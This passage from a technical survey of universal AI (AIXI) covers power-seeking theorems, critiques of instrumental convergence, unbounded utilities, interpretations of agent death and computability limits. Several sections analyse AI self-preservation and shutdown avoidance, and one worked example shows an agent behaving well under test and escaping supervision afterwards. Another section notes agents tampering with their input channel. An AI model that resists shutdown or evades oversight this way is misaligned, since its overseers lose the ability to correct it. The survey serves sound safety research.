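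Some kinds of self-preservation don't require a long horizon. An agent that looks only one step ahead will avoid an off switch if being switched off would mean losing the next reward. But it won't give up any of that reward to avoid being switched off later.

### Optimal policies and power

In these examples, we chose the rewards so that resources would be useful. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what happens across many possible reward functions. They study Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the agent knows how its actions lead from state to state. They define the power of a state $s$ as

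$$\text{POWER}(s) \;=\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\bigr],$$

where $R$ is a randomly chosen reward function and $V_R^*$ is the (unnormalized) sum of discounted rewards under the best policy for it. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer influence.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor, from which it moves to any one of 99 rooms and stays there. Each state has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 0.99, the average of the best of 99 draws. These numbers are the same for every discount factor, but the agent's interest in the rooms is not. With $n$ rooms, the probability that staying on is optimal is

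$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For 99 rooms, this is 50 percent at a discount factor of 0, 74.5 percent at 0.5, 94.1 percent at 0.9 and 98.5 percent at 0.99. At a discount factor of 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so it compares the corridor with shutdown and ignores the rooms. Turner's post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* describes this short-sighted case as one without instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with many different goals to pursue the same means.

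Turner and colleagues' theorems start from any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so the rewards need not be random. An action "tends" to be optimal if at least as many shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

One of their theorems applies to all discount factors, but only if the paths open to the agent after one action include an exact copy of the paths open after the other. Even the example with the rooms doesn't meet this condition, because shutdown takes one step and reaching a room takes two. Another theorem covers many more environments, including this one, but only for agents that maximize average reward. They conclude from it that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

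Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, with a discount factor near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The shutdown result doesn't carry over directly to AIXI, because a finite Markov decision process always has a policy with the highest average reward, but the general environments that AIXI faces may not have one.

Trained systems are rarely optimal, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality requirement. The paper calls a decision-maker retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its training goal, redirects it to different outcomes. For example, if a procedure goes to whichever of 100 final states its parameter specifies, and only one of them is shutdown, 99 of the 100 settings keep it running. The paper shows that retargetability is enough for power-seeking tendencies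 across a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random, and applies the theory to agents that learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

This drops the assumption of optimality, but the horizon still matters. We can retarget a procedure that responds only to the next state toward different next states, but not toward different distant outcomes, so it would have no general tendency to enter the corridor.

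### From options to disempowerment

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems are far from showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent may not do whatever it takes to get it. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other values count against it. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in order to gain power.

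Avoiding shutdown doesn't establish this. An agent may keep its options open to help people. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also questions the counting of reward functions. Suppose we add a region called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 900 states, then in the example with 99 rooms it contains the best of the 1,000 final states for 90 percent of reward functions. A very patient agent would usually go there, so adding Dreamland would easily solve the shutdown problem. If we reply that a sensible agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, we can no longer infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

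This objection succeeds against any forecast that relies on the count alone, because the count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, much as AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine. The objection doesn't affect the investment example, where the agent has a definite reward and a definite opportunity to increase it.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent pursues the rewards it actually has, not rearranged versions of them. If shutdown has the highest reward, the agent shuts down, even if most rearrangements would keep it running. The theorems therefore support a forecast only if training is about as likely to produce one arrangement as another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers try to choose good ones, but they suspect that harmless ones may be hard to specify.

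### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell focus on agents that plan far ahead. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer plans that it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. If people can withhold its reward, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind has an incentive to stop them from doing so. They argue that testing such agents is likely to be dangerous or uninformative, and that governments should therefore prevent developers from building them.

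The horizon affects what a test can reveal. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step under supervision and would earn 1 per step if it escaped. During a 100-step test, an escape attempt has a 70 percent chance of success, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever. After the test, escape is certain to succeed.

| Discount factor | Value of trying now | Value of waiting until the test ends |
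|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The impatient agent tries to escape during the test, when its supervisors have some chance of stopping it. The patient agent behaves well for all 100 steps and escapes afterwards. A short horizon makes an agent less willing to prepare for an escape or wait for a better opportunity, but it does not make the agent safe, because both agents would escape if they could.

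A limit on the discount factor restricts how many steps ahead an agent looks, not how much time those steps cover. A horizon of 44 steps is less than a minute if the agent acts once a second and about six weeks if it acts once a day. The protection also depends on how much the agent can achieve in each step, since a more capable agent may need fewer steps to acquire the same resources.

Experiments suggest that trained agents can also gather resources without any long-term plan. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to collect keys and open chests. In new environments with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and caused deforestation in other environments. Neither agent seems to have been planning far ahead, since the first gathered keys that no longer helped it and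 the second destroyed its own future supply of trees.

Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on broader data, and reports that GPT-4o refused to give people tumours for research when asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. That answer is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but much weaker evidence about how an agent would act after training that rewarded it for long-term results.

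## What must be true of the agent's utilities?

A summable discount keeps AIXI's expected reward finite only because each reward lies between fixed limits. If rewards had no such limits, the expected reward at the next step might already be infinite, and discounting later steps would not help. Under a universal prior, every unbounded computable utility has this problem.

### Why unbounded utilities diverge

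Suppose a screen will show a whole number at the next step, and the agent's utility is that number. The agent's hypotheses include, for each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, a program that shows $2^{2^k}$, so the numbers are 4, 16, 256 and so on. For $k = 10$ the number has 309 digits, but the program is short because it can produce the number from $k$ and an instruction to keep squaring. Suppose the rest of the program, including the part that reproduces the agent's history so far, takes 100 bits. In a standard code, $k$ takes 5 bits if it is between 4 and 7, and 7 bits if it is between 8 and 15.

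| $k$ | Utility | Program length | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2^{32}$ | 105 bits | $2^{-73}$ |
| 6 | $2^{64}$ | 105 bits | $2^{-41}$ |
| 7 | $2^{128}$ | 105 bits | $2^{23}$ |
| 8 | $2^{256}$ | 107 bits | $2^{149}$ |

Each utility is the square of the one before, while the weight barely changes. The hypothesis with $k = 7$ adds about 8 million to the expected utility, the next one adds about $7 \times 10^{44}$, and the sum does not converge. These programs show the same numbers whatever the agent does, so the same terms appear in the expected utility of every policy. No policy therefore has a finite expected utility, and AIXI cannot choose one by picking the highest.

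De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a computable utility has finite expectations if and only if it is bounded. That proof is for a simple setting in which the environment turns one whole number into another. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the divergence result to an agent that acts repeatedly, under four assumptions:

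- The prior gives a positive probability to every deterministic environment that a program can compute. It may include other hypotheses too.
- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on the probability of each such environment from the environment's code.
- Utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts.
- Utility is computably unbounded. For every number $m$, some finite stretch of percepts that continues the history so far allows a program to verify that the utility will exceed $m$.

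Every policy's expected utility is then infinite or undefined. If the utility is also computably unbounded in the negative direction, it is always undefined.

The general proof replaces $2^{2^k}$ with numbers that grow faster than any computable function. Let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs prints before halting. For each $j$, one of these programs yields an environment with a utility of at least $B(j)$. By the second assumption, that environment's probability is greater than $1/f(j)$ for some computable function $f$. But $B(j)$ exceeds $f(j)$ for infinitely many $j$, so infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the sum.

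### Can a different prior help?

We could penalize complexity more heavily, for instance by giving a program of length $L$ the weight $2^{-2^L}$ instead of $2^{-L}$. In the screen example, this only moves the problem to larger $k$. At $k = 113$ the weight times the utility is exactly 1, and at $k = 114$ it is $2^{2^{113}}$.

Any other penalty that a program can compute from the length fails too. AIXI's own weights are incomputable, but a program can approximate them from below, which is enough to satisfy de Blanc's second assumption. We run the approximation until it first rises above zero and use that value as the lower bound.

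A penalty can keep the total expected utility finite if it depends on the utility itself. If we divide the weight of each hypothesis by the utility it offers, each one contributes no more than its old weight, and the total is finite. But some computable hypotheses offer infinite expected utility, so they get no weight, which violates the premise that every hypothesis has some. In the St. Petersburg lottery, for example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2^n$ if that happens on toss $n$. The expected payment is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, which is infinite. The penalty also makes beliefs depend on desires, so two agents with the same evidence could disagree about the facts because they want different things.

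*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) discusses a leverage penalty, which makes it improbable that one decision affects an enormous number of people. Christiano thinks this may suit questions about a single person's influence but not questions about the value of whole universes. If one person could affect a vast number of people, there could also be a vast number of people in ordinary situations whose similar decisions together have equally high stakes.

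Christiano's own theorem uses neither a prior nor computability. Start with an outcome $X_0$ and a series $X_1, X_2, X_4, \dots$ in which each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before, in the sense that an even chance of the next outcome or $X_0$ is better than the present one for certain. Now consider the lottery

$$X_\infty = \tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac14 X_1 + \tfrac18 X_2 + \tfrac1{16} X_4 + \cdots$$

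If we replace each prize with the better gamble, an even chance of $X_0$ or the next prize, the chance of $X_0$ becomes 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, the chance of $X_1$ becomes 1/4, the chance of $X_2$ becomes 1/8, and so on. We have improved every prize but ended up with the original lottery, $X_\infty$, so $X_\infty$ is better than itself.

The argument assumes that improving every prize improves a lottery, even one with infinitely many prizes, and that the agent has preferences about such lotteries at all. Some readers of Christiano's essay reject the second assumption and would allow unbounded utilities as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough. That position is consistent, but an agent with a universal prior can't adopt it, because its ordinary beliefs already contain a St. Petersburg lottery for any unbounded computable utility.

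### Changing the utility instead

According to de Blanc, the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. A proof by the philosopher Vann McGee separately supports this remedy. According to *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, McGee showed that an agent with unbounded utilities will, under reasonable assumptions about its beliefs, accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

A drawback of bounded utilities is that they force an agent to care less and less about further gains. Suppose a life of $N$ years has a utility of $1 - 2^{-N/100}$. A thousand years are worth 0.99902, so the agent would refuse to exchange them for a 99.9 percent chance of living forever. People who think that refusal is wrong may have preferences that AIXI cannot represent. Christiano considers rejecting unbounded utilities the easiest solution, but adds that they describe what someone prefers, and we may not be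 free to reject someone's preferences.

De Blanc also mentions incomputable utilities, giving the example of an agent that values the Kolmogorov complexity of its percepts. Complexity has no upper limit, but no program can verify that it is high, so the theorem doesn't apply. De Blanc states that every policy then has a finite expected utility. This is true for the very steep prior that De Blanc uses as an illustration, in which the $i$-th program has a weight of $2^{-i}$, but not for AIXI's weights. Under AIXI's weights, the numbers with $N$ binary digits have a combined weight of at least some constant divided by $N^2$, and most of them have a complexity of about $N$ or more. Together they add at least roughly a constant divided by $N$ to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite when summed over all $N$, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

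The theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy requires bounded utility, though Solomonoff's prediction theorem does not. When utility is bounded, small errors in probability cause only small errors in value. If rewards are unbounded, an error of $2^{-100}$ in the probability of a reward of $2^{200}$ would change the expected value by $2^{100}$.

### Goals that no finite evidence can settle

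A program that calculates the utility of an infinite history must give its answer after reading only part of that history. Suppose it gives the utility to within 0.01 after reading 500 steps. It gives the same answer for any other history with the same first 500 steps, so the two utilities differ by at most 0.02. Computable utilities are therefore continuous: for any history and any margin, some finite initial part of the history determines its utility to within that margin. Discounted reward is continuous in this sense. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 44 steps determine the normalized total to within 0.01.

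A utility function that is 1 if nobody ever presses the button and 0 otherwise fails this requirement. Even after a million steps without a press, the utility could still be 0 or 1, because someone may press the button later. The goal "someone eventually presses the button" fails for the same reason. Many things people want have this form, such as a species never dying out.

We can approximate such a goal with a continuous one, for example by subtracting $0.99^t$ if someone presses the button at step $t$. But a press at step 1,000 then lowers the utility by only about 0.00004, so an agent with this utility would hardly try to prevent it.

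Continuity also implies boundedness when the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, as AIXI does. If the utilities had no upper limit, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would begin histories with arbitrarily high utilities. The same would be true of some second step after it, and so on. These steps would form an infinite history, and the possible utilities would still have no upper limit after any finite part of it, which contradicts continuity.

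So for AIXI, every computable utility is bounded, and de Blanc's divergence cannot occur. This conclusion does not apply to the screen example because a single percept there could be any whole number. If the screen showed the number one digit at a time, the digits would never end in some history, and the utility would not be continuous at that history.

Wyeth and Hutter's proof that an optimal policy exists assumes only that the agent's utility function is continuous, not that it is computable. An agent whose discount factor is a number that no program can calculate still has an optimal policy, although nobody could compute its utilities. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, because an agent that wants nobody to press the button may still have an optimal policy, which is to leave the button alone.

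### Should we require computable utilities?

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that requiring utility to be computable excludes reasonable preferences. The main example is the procrastination paradox. You get 10 units of utility if you push a button on any day, and −10 if you never push it. You can always put off the push for one more day without losing utility, but if you put it off forever you end up with 20 units less. This utility is not computable, because a program looking for the day of the push would search forever if the button was never pushed.

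The requirement seems natural if utility is a function of complete worlds that the agent has to evaluate. Demski proposes instead to follow Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who assigned desirability directly to events, such as "I push the button tomorrow", so that the agent never has to evaluate a whole infinite history. The desirability of an event must be the average of the desirabilities of its parts, weighted by probability.

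For example, suppose you assign a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on. Your expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a push, the probability of a later push falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After ten days without a push, the expected utility is about −9.98. These numbers are all easy to calculate, and all are below the 10 you would get for pushing now, so you push immediately.

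A reviewer of Demski's essay replies that the calculation is easy only because the example uses simple beliefs. Suppose a machine runs a random program and pushes the button on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. We could simulate this process, so the beliefs about each day are computable. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The reviewer also doubts that we need incomputable utilities and would rather understand the computable case first.

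This example matters for universal agents because their hypotheses include every process of this kind. An agent could still compute better and better lower bounds on the probability of a push by waiting for more programs to halt, but it would never know how close it was to the true value. Demski's proposal therefore makes preferences about the infinite future coherent without making them easy to act on, as Demski admits. When waiting brings a real benefit, an agent of the kind Demski favours could keep believing that it will push the button later and never do so, and this belief would not violate any rule of coherence.

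### Death as zero reward

So far we have assumed that every history goes on forever. But AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, and the utility function has to assign some value to the missing probability.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy chooses actions in response to percepts, so the agent stops acting when the percepts stop. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes value, an environment in which the percepts may stop is equivalent to one in which the agent may enter a permanent state with a reward of 0. The two are equivalent because rewards of 0 add nothing to the total.

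Suppose an agent can either live forever with a reward of 0.5 per step or take an action that is certain to end its history. Living has a value of 0.5 and death a value of 0, so the agent chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the value of living falls to −0.5. The value of death stays at 0 because there are no rewards after death to subtract from, so the agent now chooses death.

The shift reverses the decision only because some histories end. If all histories continued, it would lower the value of every policy by the same amount and make no difference. Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes any action that leads to certain immediate death. The claim that AIXI would preserve itself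 therefore depends on both AIXI's beliefs and the convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" suggests using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became able to. The paper acknowledges that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a fairly safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

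### An agent that comes to think it is safe

An agent that has to learn its environment also becomes overconfident about survival. Suppose the true environment has a 10 percent chance of ending the history at each step. AIXI also considers a safe version of this environment, which gives the percepts the same relative probabilities but never ends the history. Each time the agent survives, the true hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the safe one. If the agent considers only these two hypotheses and starts with equal weight on each, then after 50 steps it gives the true one a probability of about 0.5 percent, even though its chance of dying at the next step is still 10 percent.

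Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn anything after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it takes, goes to zero as its history continues.

This applies only to risks the agent has taken. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets the same percepts whether or not the cliff is dangerous, so its belief that the cliff is dangerous doesn't change. AIXI may therefore continue to fear the risks it avoids while growing more confident about those it repeatedly survives.

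### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose another interpretation. When a program stops producing output, it may simply have no further prediction to offer, and the history may well continue. The missing probability is then probability that the agent doesn't know how to distribute. They evaluate policies by assuming the worst about it:

$$\text{value} \;=\; \min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_p[u],$$

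where $u$ is the utility and $p$ ranges over all proper probability distributions that give every event at least the probability that the semimeasure gives it. This minimum equals the Choquet integral, a kind of average that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954 and that also works when probabilities don't add up.

The earlier coin-tossing program gives each possible first bit a probability of 1/4, which leaves 1/2 missing. Suppose a first bit of 0 has utility 1 and a first bit of 1 has utility 3. In the worst case, the missing 1/2 all goes to the bit 0, so the value is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5. If we instead treat the missing 1/2 as the probability of death, and give death utility 0, the value is 1.

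The two interpretations give the same value for AIXI's usual rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the standard value if the possible rewards are finite in number, never negative and include 0. The worst possible continuation is then an endless run of zero rewards, which is worth the same as death.

They differ when 0 is not the lowest possible reward. The table uses the earlier choice between staying alive with a reward of 0.5 per step and taking an action after which the percepts stop.

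| Possible rewards | Living | Stopping, as death | Stopping, as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Under the ignorance interpretation, the agent prefers living in every row, because shifting the rewards changes the worst case by the same amount. Self-preservation no longer depends on where the reward scale starts.

Interpreting the end of the percepts as ignorance rather than death can also make an agent take more risks. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action either gives 2 or ends the percepts, each with probability 1/2. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, so always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If the end of the percepts means death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3. If it means ignorance, the value is 4/3, because the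 lowest reward in this environment is 1 and so even the worst possible continuation gives 1 per step.

Solomonoff suggested a third method, which divides the missing probability among the percepts in proportion to the probabilities they already have. In the example, this removes the risk, so the risky policy is worth 2. An agent with the same semimeasure would avoid the risky action under one interpretation and choose it under the other two.

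### Which interpretation is right?

In the essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth gives two arguments against the death interpretation. First, AIXI gives noticeable probability to its percepts ending after any history with a short description, and most such histories have nothing to do with danger. Second, AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to stop. It might predict a blank camera image and actions that no longer have any effect.

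If that is right, we can infer little from the result about negative rewards about how AIXI would treat an off switch. Its behavior would depend on the reward it expects to receive alongside the blank images. The safety device that Martin and colleagues suggest would then fail if the agent expected lower rewards after its destruction than before it.

Wyeth is not fully convinced by the alternative either, and sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst about what one doesn't know. One reader replied that an agent can't steer events it doesn't understand, so those events will probably go worse for it than the ones it controls. This supports some caution, but not assuming that everything unknown will turn out as badly as possible. Normalization avoids that pessimism. Wyeth also notes that when an adversary chooses some of the bits in a sequence, the normalized mixture can learn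 to predict certain other bits that the ordinary mixture fails to learn.

### Goals other than reward

The designer must choose an interpretation when AIXI pursues something other than reward. Wyeth and Hutter's general version maximizes any continuous utility over histories. On the death interpretation, the designer has to assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. The standard formula implicitly values each step after death at 0. A designer could choose another value, and the agent would then weigh its survival against that value. With arbitrary values for finite histories, however, a policy's value is no longer always a Choquet integral, and a program may no longer be able to approximate it from below.

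Even this general version evaluates only actions and percepts. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends on percepts perhaps the most questionable one in the 2009 paper, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. Mennen proposed a variant in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), an earlier attempt to give AIXI a general utility function, because the standard agent has the same limitation. An agent that cares only about its inputs would, given the chance, tamper with its input channel to observe good things instead of making them happen. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth doesn't expect writing down a utility function that is both safe and useful to be easy.

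## What is left when computation is limited?

AIXI's forecasts are sums over infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can tell which of those programs will ever produce another symbol. A real reasoner has to stop calculating at some point and give an answer, so it can't be a universal predictor in the full sense. It can still do nearly as well as every predictor in a limited class, but the computation required usually grows exponentially with the length of those predictors' programs.

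### A sequence that defeats any program

Hilary Putnam published the basic argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for inductive reasoning. Putnam thought such rules should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. No rules can meet both requirements. The sequence mentioned earlier always continues with the bit to which a given forecaster assigns the lower probability (or either bit in a tie). If the forecaster is computable, so is the sequence, and the forecaster never learns to predict it.

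Laplace's rule gives the next bit a probability of being 1 equal to (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). We can build a sequence that it predicts badly by always choosing the bit it gives the lower probability, and choosing 1 when there is a tie. The rule starts at 1/2, so we choose 1. It then gives 1 a probability of 2/3, so we choose 0, which brings the probability back to 1/2. Continuing in this way produces the obvious pattern 101010…. A forecaster that also looks for alternation will learn this sequence, but the same construction produces a different one that it fails to learn.

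Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, includes predictors that may stop producing output. This larger class has universal members, including the universal mixture. But as Sterkenburg explains, this holds only for the probabilities of whole strings. A program can approximate those from below, but a forecast of the next bit is a ratio of two of them, so it can rise or fall as the estimates increase. If the estimates are 0.20 and 0.40, the forecast is 0.5. If the second estimate rises to 0.50, the forecast falls to 0.4, and if the first then rises to 0.45, the forecast rises to 0.9.

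A second construction shows that no program can approximate the forecasts from below either. Suppose one could. We print 1s until the program's lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. Each run of 1s ends, because the universal mixture's forecasts converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, including one that continues with 1s forever. The whole sequence is also computable, yet the mixture gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts this convergence.

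Sterkenburg adds that even less computable predictors do not help, since versions of the two constructions work at every higher level. Sterkenburg also rejects the defence that the universal mixture is at least a good compromise between Putnam's two conditions, because it equally fails both. If both really are requirements, Sterkenburg argues, we should conclude that there is no universal prediction method.

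The argument shows that no program can achieve the full guarantee of Solomonoff's convergence theorem. This does not contradict the theorem, which includes no claim that the mixture is computable.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Some incomputable quantities are further out of reach than others.

| Level | What an ordinary program can provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | An answer to any chosen accuracy | The forecasts of Laplace's rule |
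| Lower semicomputable | Rising estimates that approach the answer, with an unknown error | The universal mixture's probability for a string |
| Limit computable | Estimates that may rise and fall but eventually settle, with no signal of when | The mixture's forecast of the next symbol |
| Higher levels | No estimates that are sure to settle on the answer | The same forecast after removing all programs that stop producing output |

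Leike and Hutter place AIXI on this scale in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). They argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research.

AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine is used. Suppose a program could calculate its choices. Some computable environment would run this program and give a reward of 0 while the agent's actions matched the program's, and 1 forever after the first mismatch. AIXI would learn to predict the zeros, so the value it expected from following the program would fall towards 0. But this environment has some positive prior weight $w$ and has predicted every percept correctly, so deviating would be worth at least $w$. AIXI would eventually deviate, contradicting the assumption that the program calculates its choices.

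How far AIXI is from being computable depends on the horizon, the definition of value, and whether we require exactly optimal actions. The table gives upper bounds, where 0 means computable and 1 means limit computable. Each further level requires a more powerful oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can decide.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a margin $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
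|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never stops | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an endless future, counting rewards only in histories that never end | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an endless future, counting every reward received | 2 | 1 |

The margin lowers the level because it deals with ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, which one has the higher estimate may keep changing, so a program that always favours the higher estimate may never settle on an action. If it switches only when the other action looks better by more than 0.01, it eventually stops switching, and its final choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best. Leike and Hutter let the margin shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little.

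The definition of value matters because AIXI's mixture includes environments that may stop. Hutter's original formula for an endless future counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the history, while another gives 0.01 and then a reward of 0 forever after. The original formula gives the second action the higher value. It is also harder to approximate, because a program can never confirm that an environment will continue forever. If we instead count every reward the agent receives, and rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so the endless horizon no longer raises the level of incomputability.

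Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable under the original formula with an endless future, on specially constructed universal machines, though their abstract states the result without these conditions. In that setting, even staying within a fixed margin of optimal is not limit computable. With the revised formula, a version within any chosen margin of optimal is limit computable on every universal machine. Their companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), also gives a limit-computable version of the exploring agent BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

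A limit-computable agent is still far from one that we could run, because it has to act before it can tell whether its estimates have settled. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop calculating, the resulting predictor is computable and so can't be universal. If no program can decide this, the predictor still can't be used in practice, even though it is approximable.

### A dilemma about approximations

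Defenders of Solomonoff's theory usually respond to the problem of incomputability by saying that we can approximate the ideal. To the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, they reply that different universal priors come to agree as data accumulate. Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not agree with one another.

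Two computable forecasters can keep disagreeing however much data they see, even when the data come from a computable source. Let $p$ be any computable forecaster, and let $x$ be the computable sequence that defeats it, so that $p$ never gives the next bit of $x$ a probability above 0.5. A second forecaster, $q$, gives half of its weight to $x$ and half to $p$, so it is computable too. After ten bits of $x$, $p$ has given the data a probability of at most 1/1,024. From then on, $q$ gives each next bit of $x$ a probability of at least 0.999, while $p$ still gives it at most 0.5.

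The convergence theorem holds for the incomputable priors themselves, but no one can follow them as a method. Approximations do provide a method, but the theorem does not apply to them, so they also lack the standard answer to the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary.

The best reply to the objection that approximations disagree is that they are only tools for estimating the ideal probabilities, and two estimates can differ without casting doubt on what they estimate. For any single history, a long enough calculation brings an approximation as close to its own ideal as we like.

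But no program can calculate how long the approximation must run to be accurate enough. If one could do so for histories of every length, we could run the approximation for that long and obtain a computable universal predictor, which Putnam's argument rules out. The tools also lack a way to check their accuracy. Sterkenburg notes that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate the ideal hardly narrows the options. In Sterkenburg's view, it amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

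That advice does come with a guarantee if we limit program length and running time in advance. For example, we can take all forecasting programs of at most 30 bits, give each a million steps per forecast, and use 1/2 as the forecast of any program that doesn't finish in time. A mixture of these programs with simplicity weights is computable, and dominance still holds for this smaller class, so the mixture's total log-loss is at most 30 bits above that of any member. There may be a billion programs to run, so each forecast can take up to about $10^{15}$ steps, and each extra bit of allowed length doubles that number. Putnam's construction does not contradict the guarantee, because the sequence that defeats the mixture takes longer to compute than any member is allowed.

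### AIXI with limits on length and time

Hutter's AIXI*tl* applies a similar idea to agents. It considers every program of at most $l$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. A program could be chosen just because its estimate is too high, so AIXI*tl* first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward. At each step, it runs these programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

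This agent is computable, and its stated value is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each decision takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, and the search for proofs takes time exponential in their permitted length. With $l = 100$, there may be $10^{30}$ programs to run.

The guarantee covers only performance that a program can prove. Suppose an excellent chess program can prove only that its value is at least 0, while a mediocre one can prove that its value is at least 0.3. AIXI*tl* follows the mediocre program. On the machine with Leike's Gödel prior, AIXI*tl* cannot verify any program. AIXI*tl* therefore needs an assumption that AIXI does not, namely that programs that behave well have short proofs of their value.

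### Charging hypotheses for time

Fixed limits exclude every hypothesis that takes slightly too long. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) instead lowers the weight of slow programs gradually. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own,

$$S_{Kt}(x) \;=\; \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over programs $p$ that print the string $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps this takes. Doubling a program's running time costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. Strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$.

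Schmidhuber's version runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, a program of length $\ell$ gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps, so each program's time doubles from one phase to the next. Outputs that appear only in later phases get less weight. Up to a constant factor, this is equivalent to replacing $2^{-\ell(p)}$ in the formula with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$.

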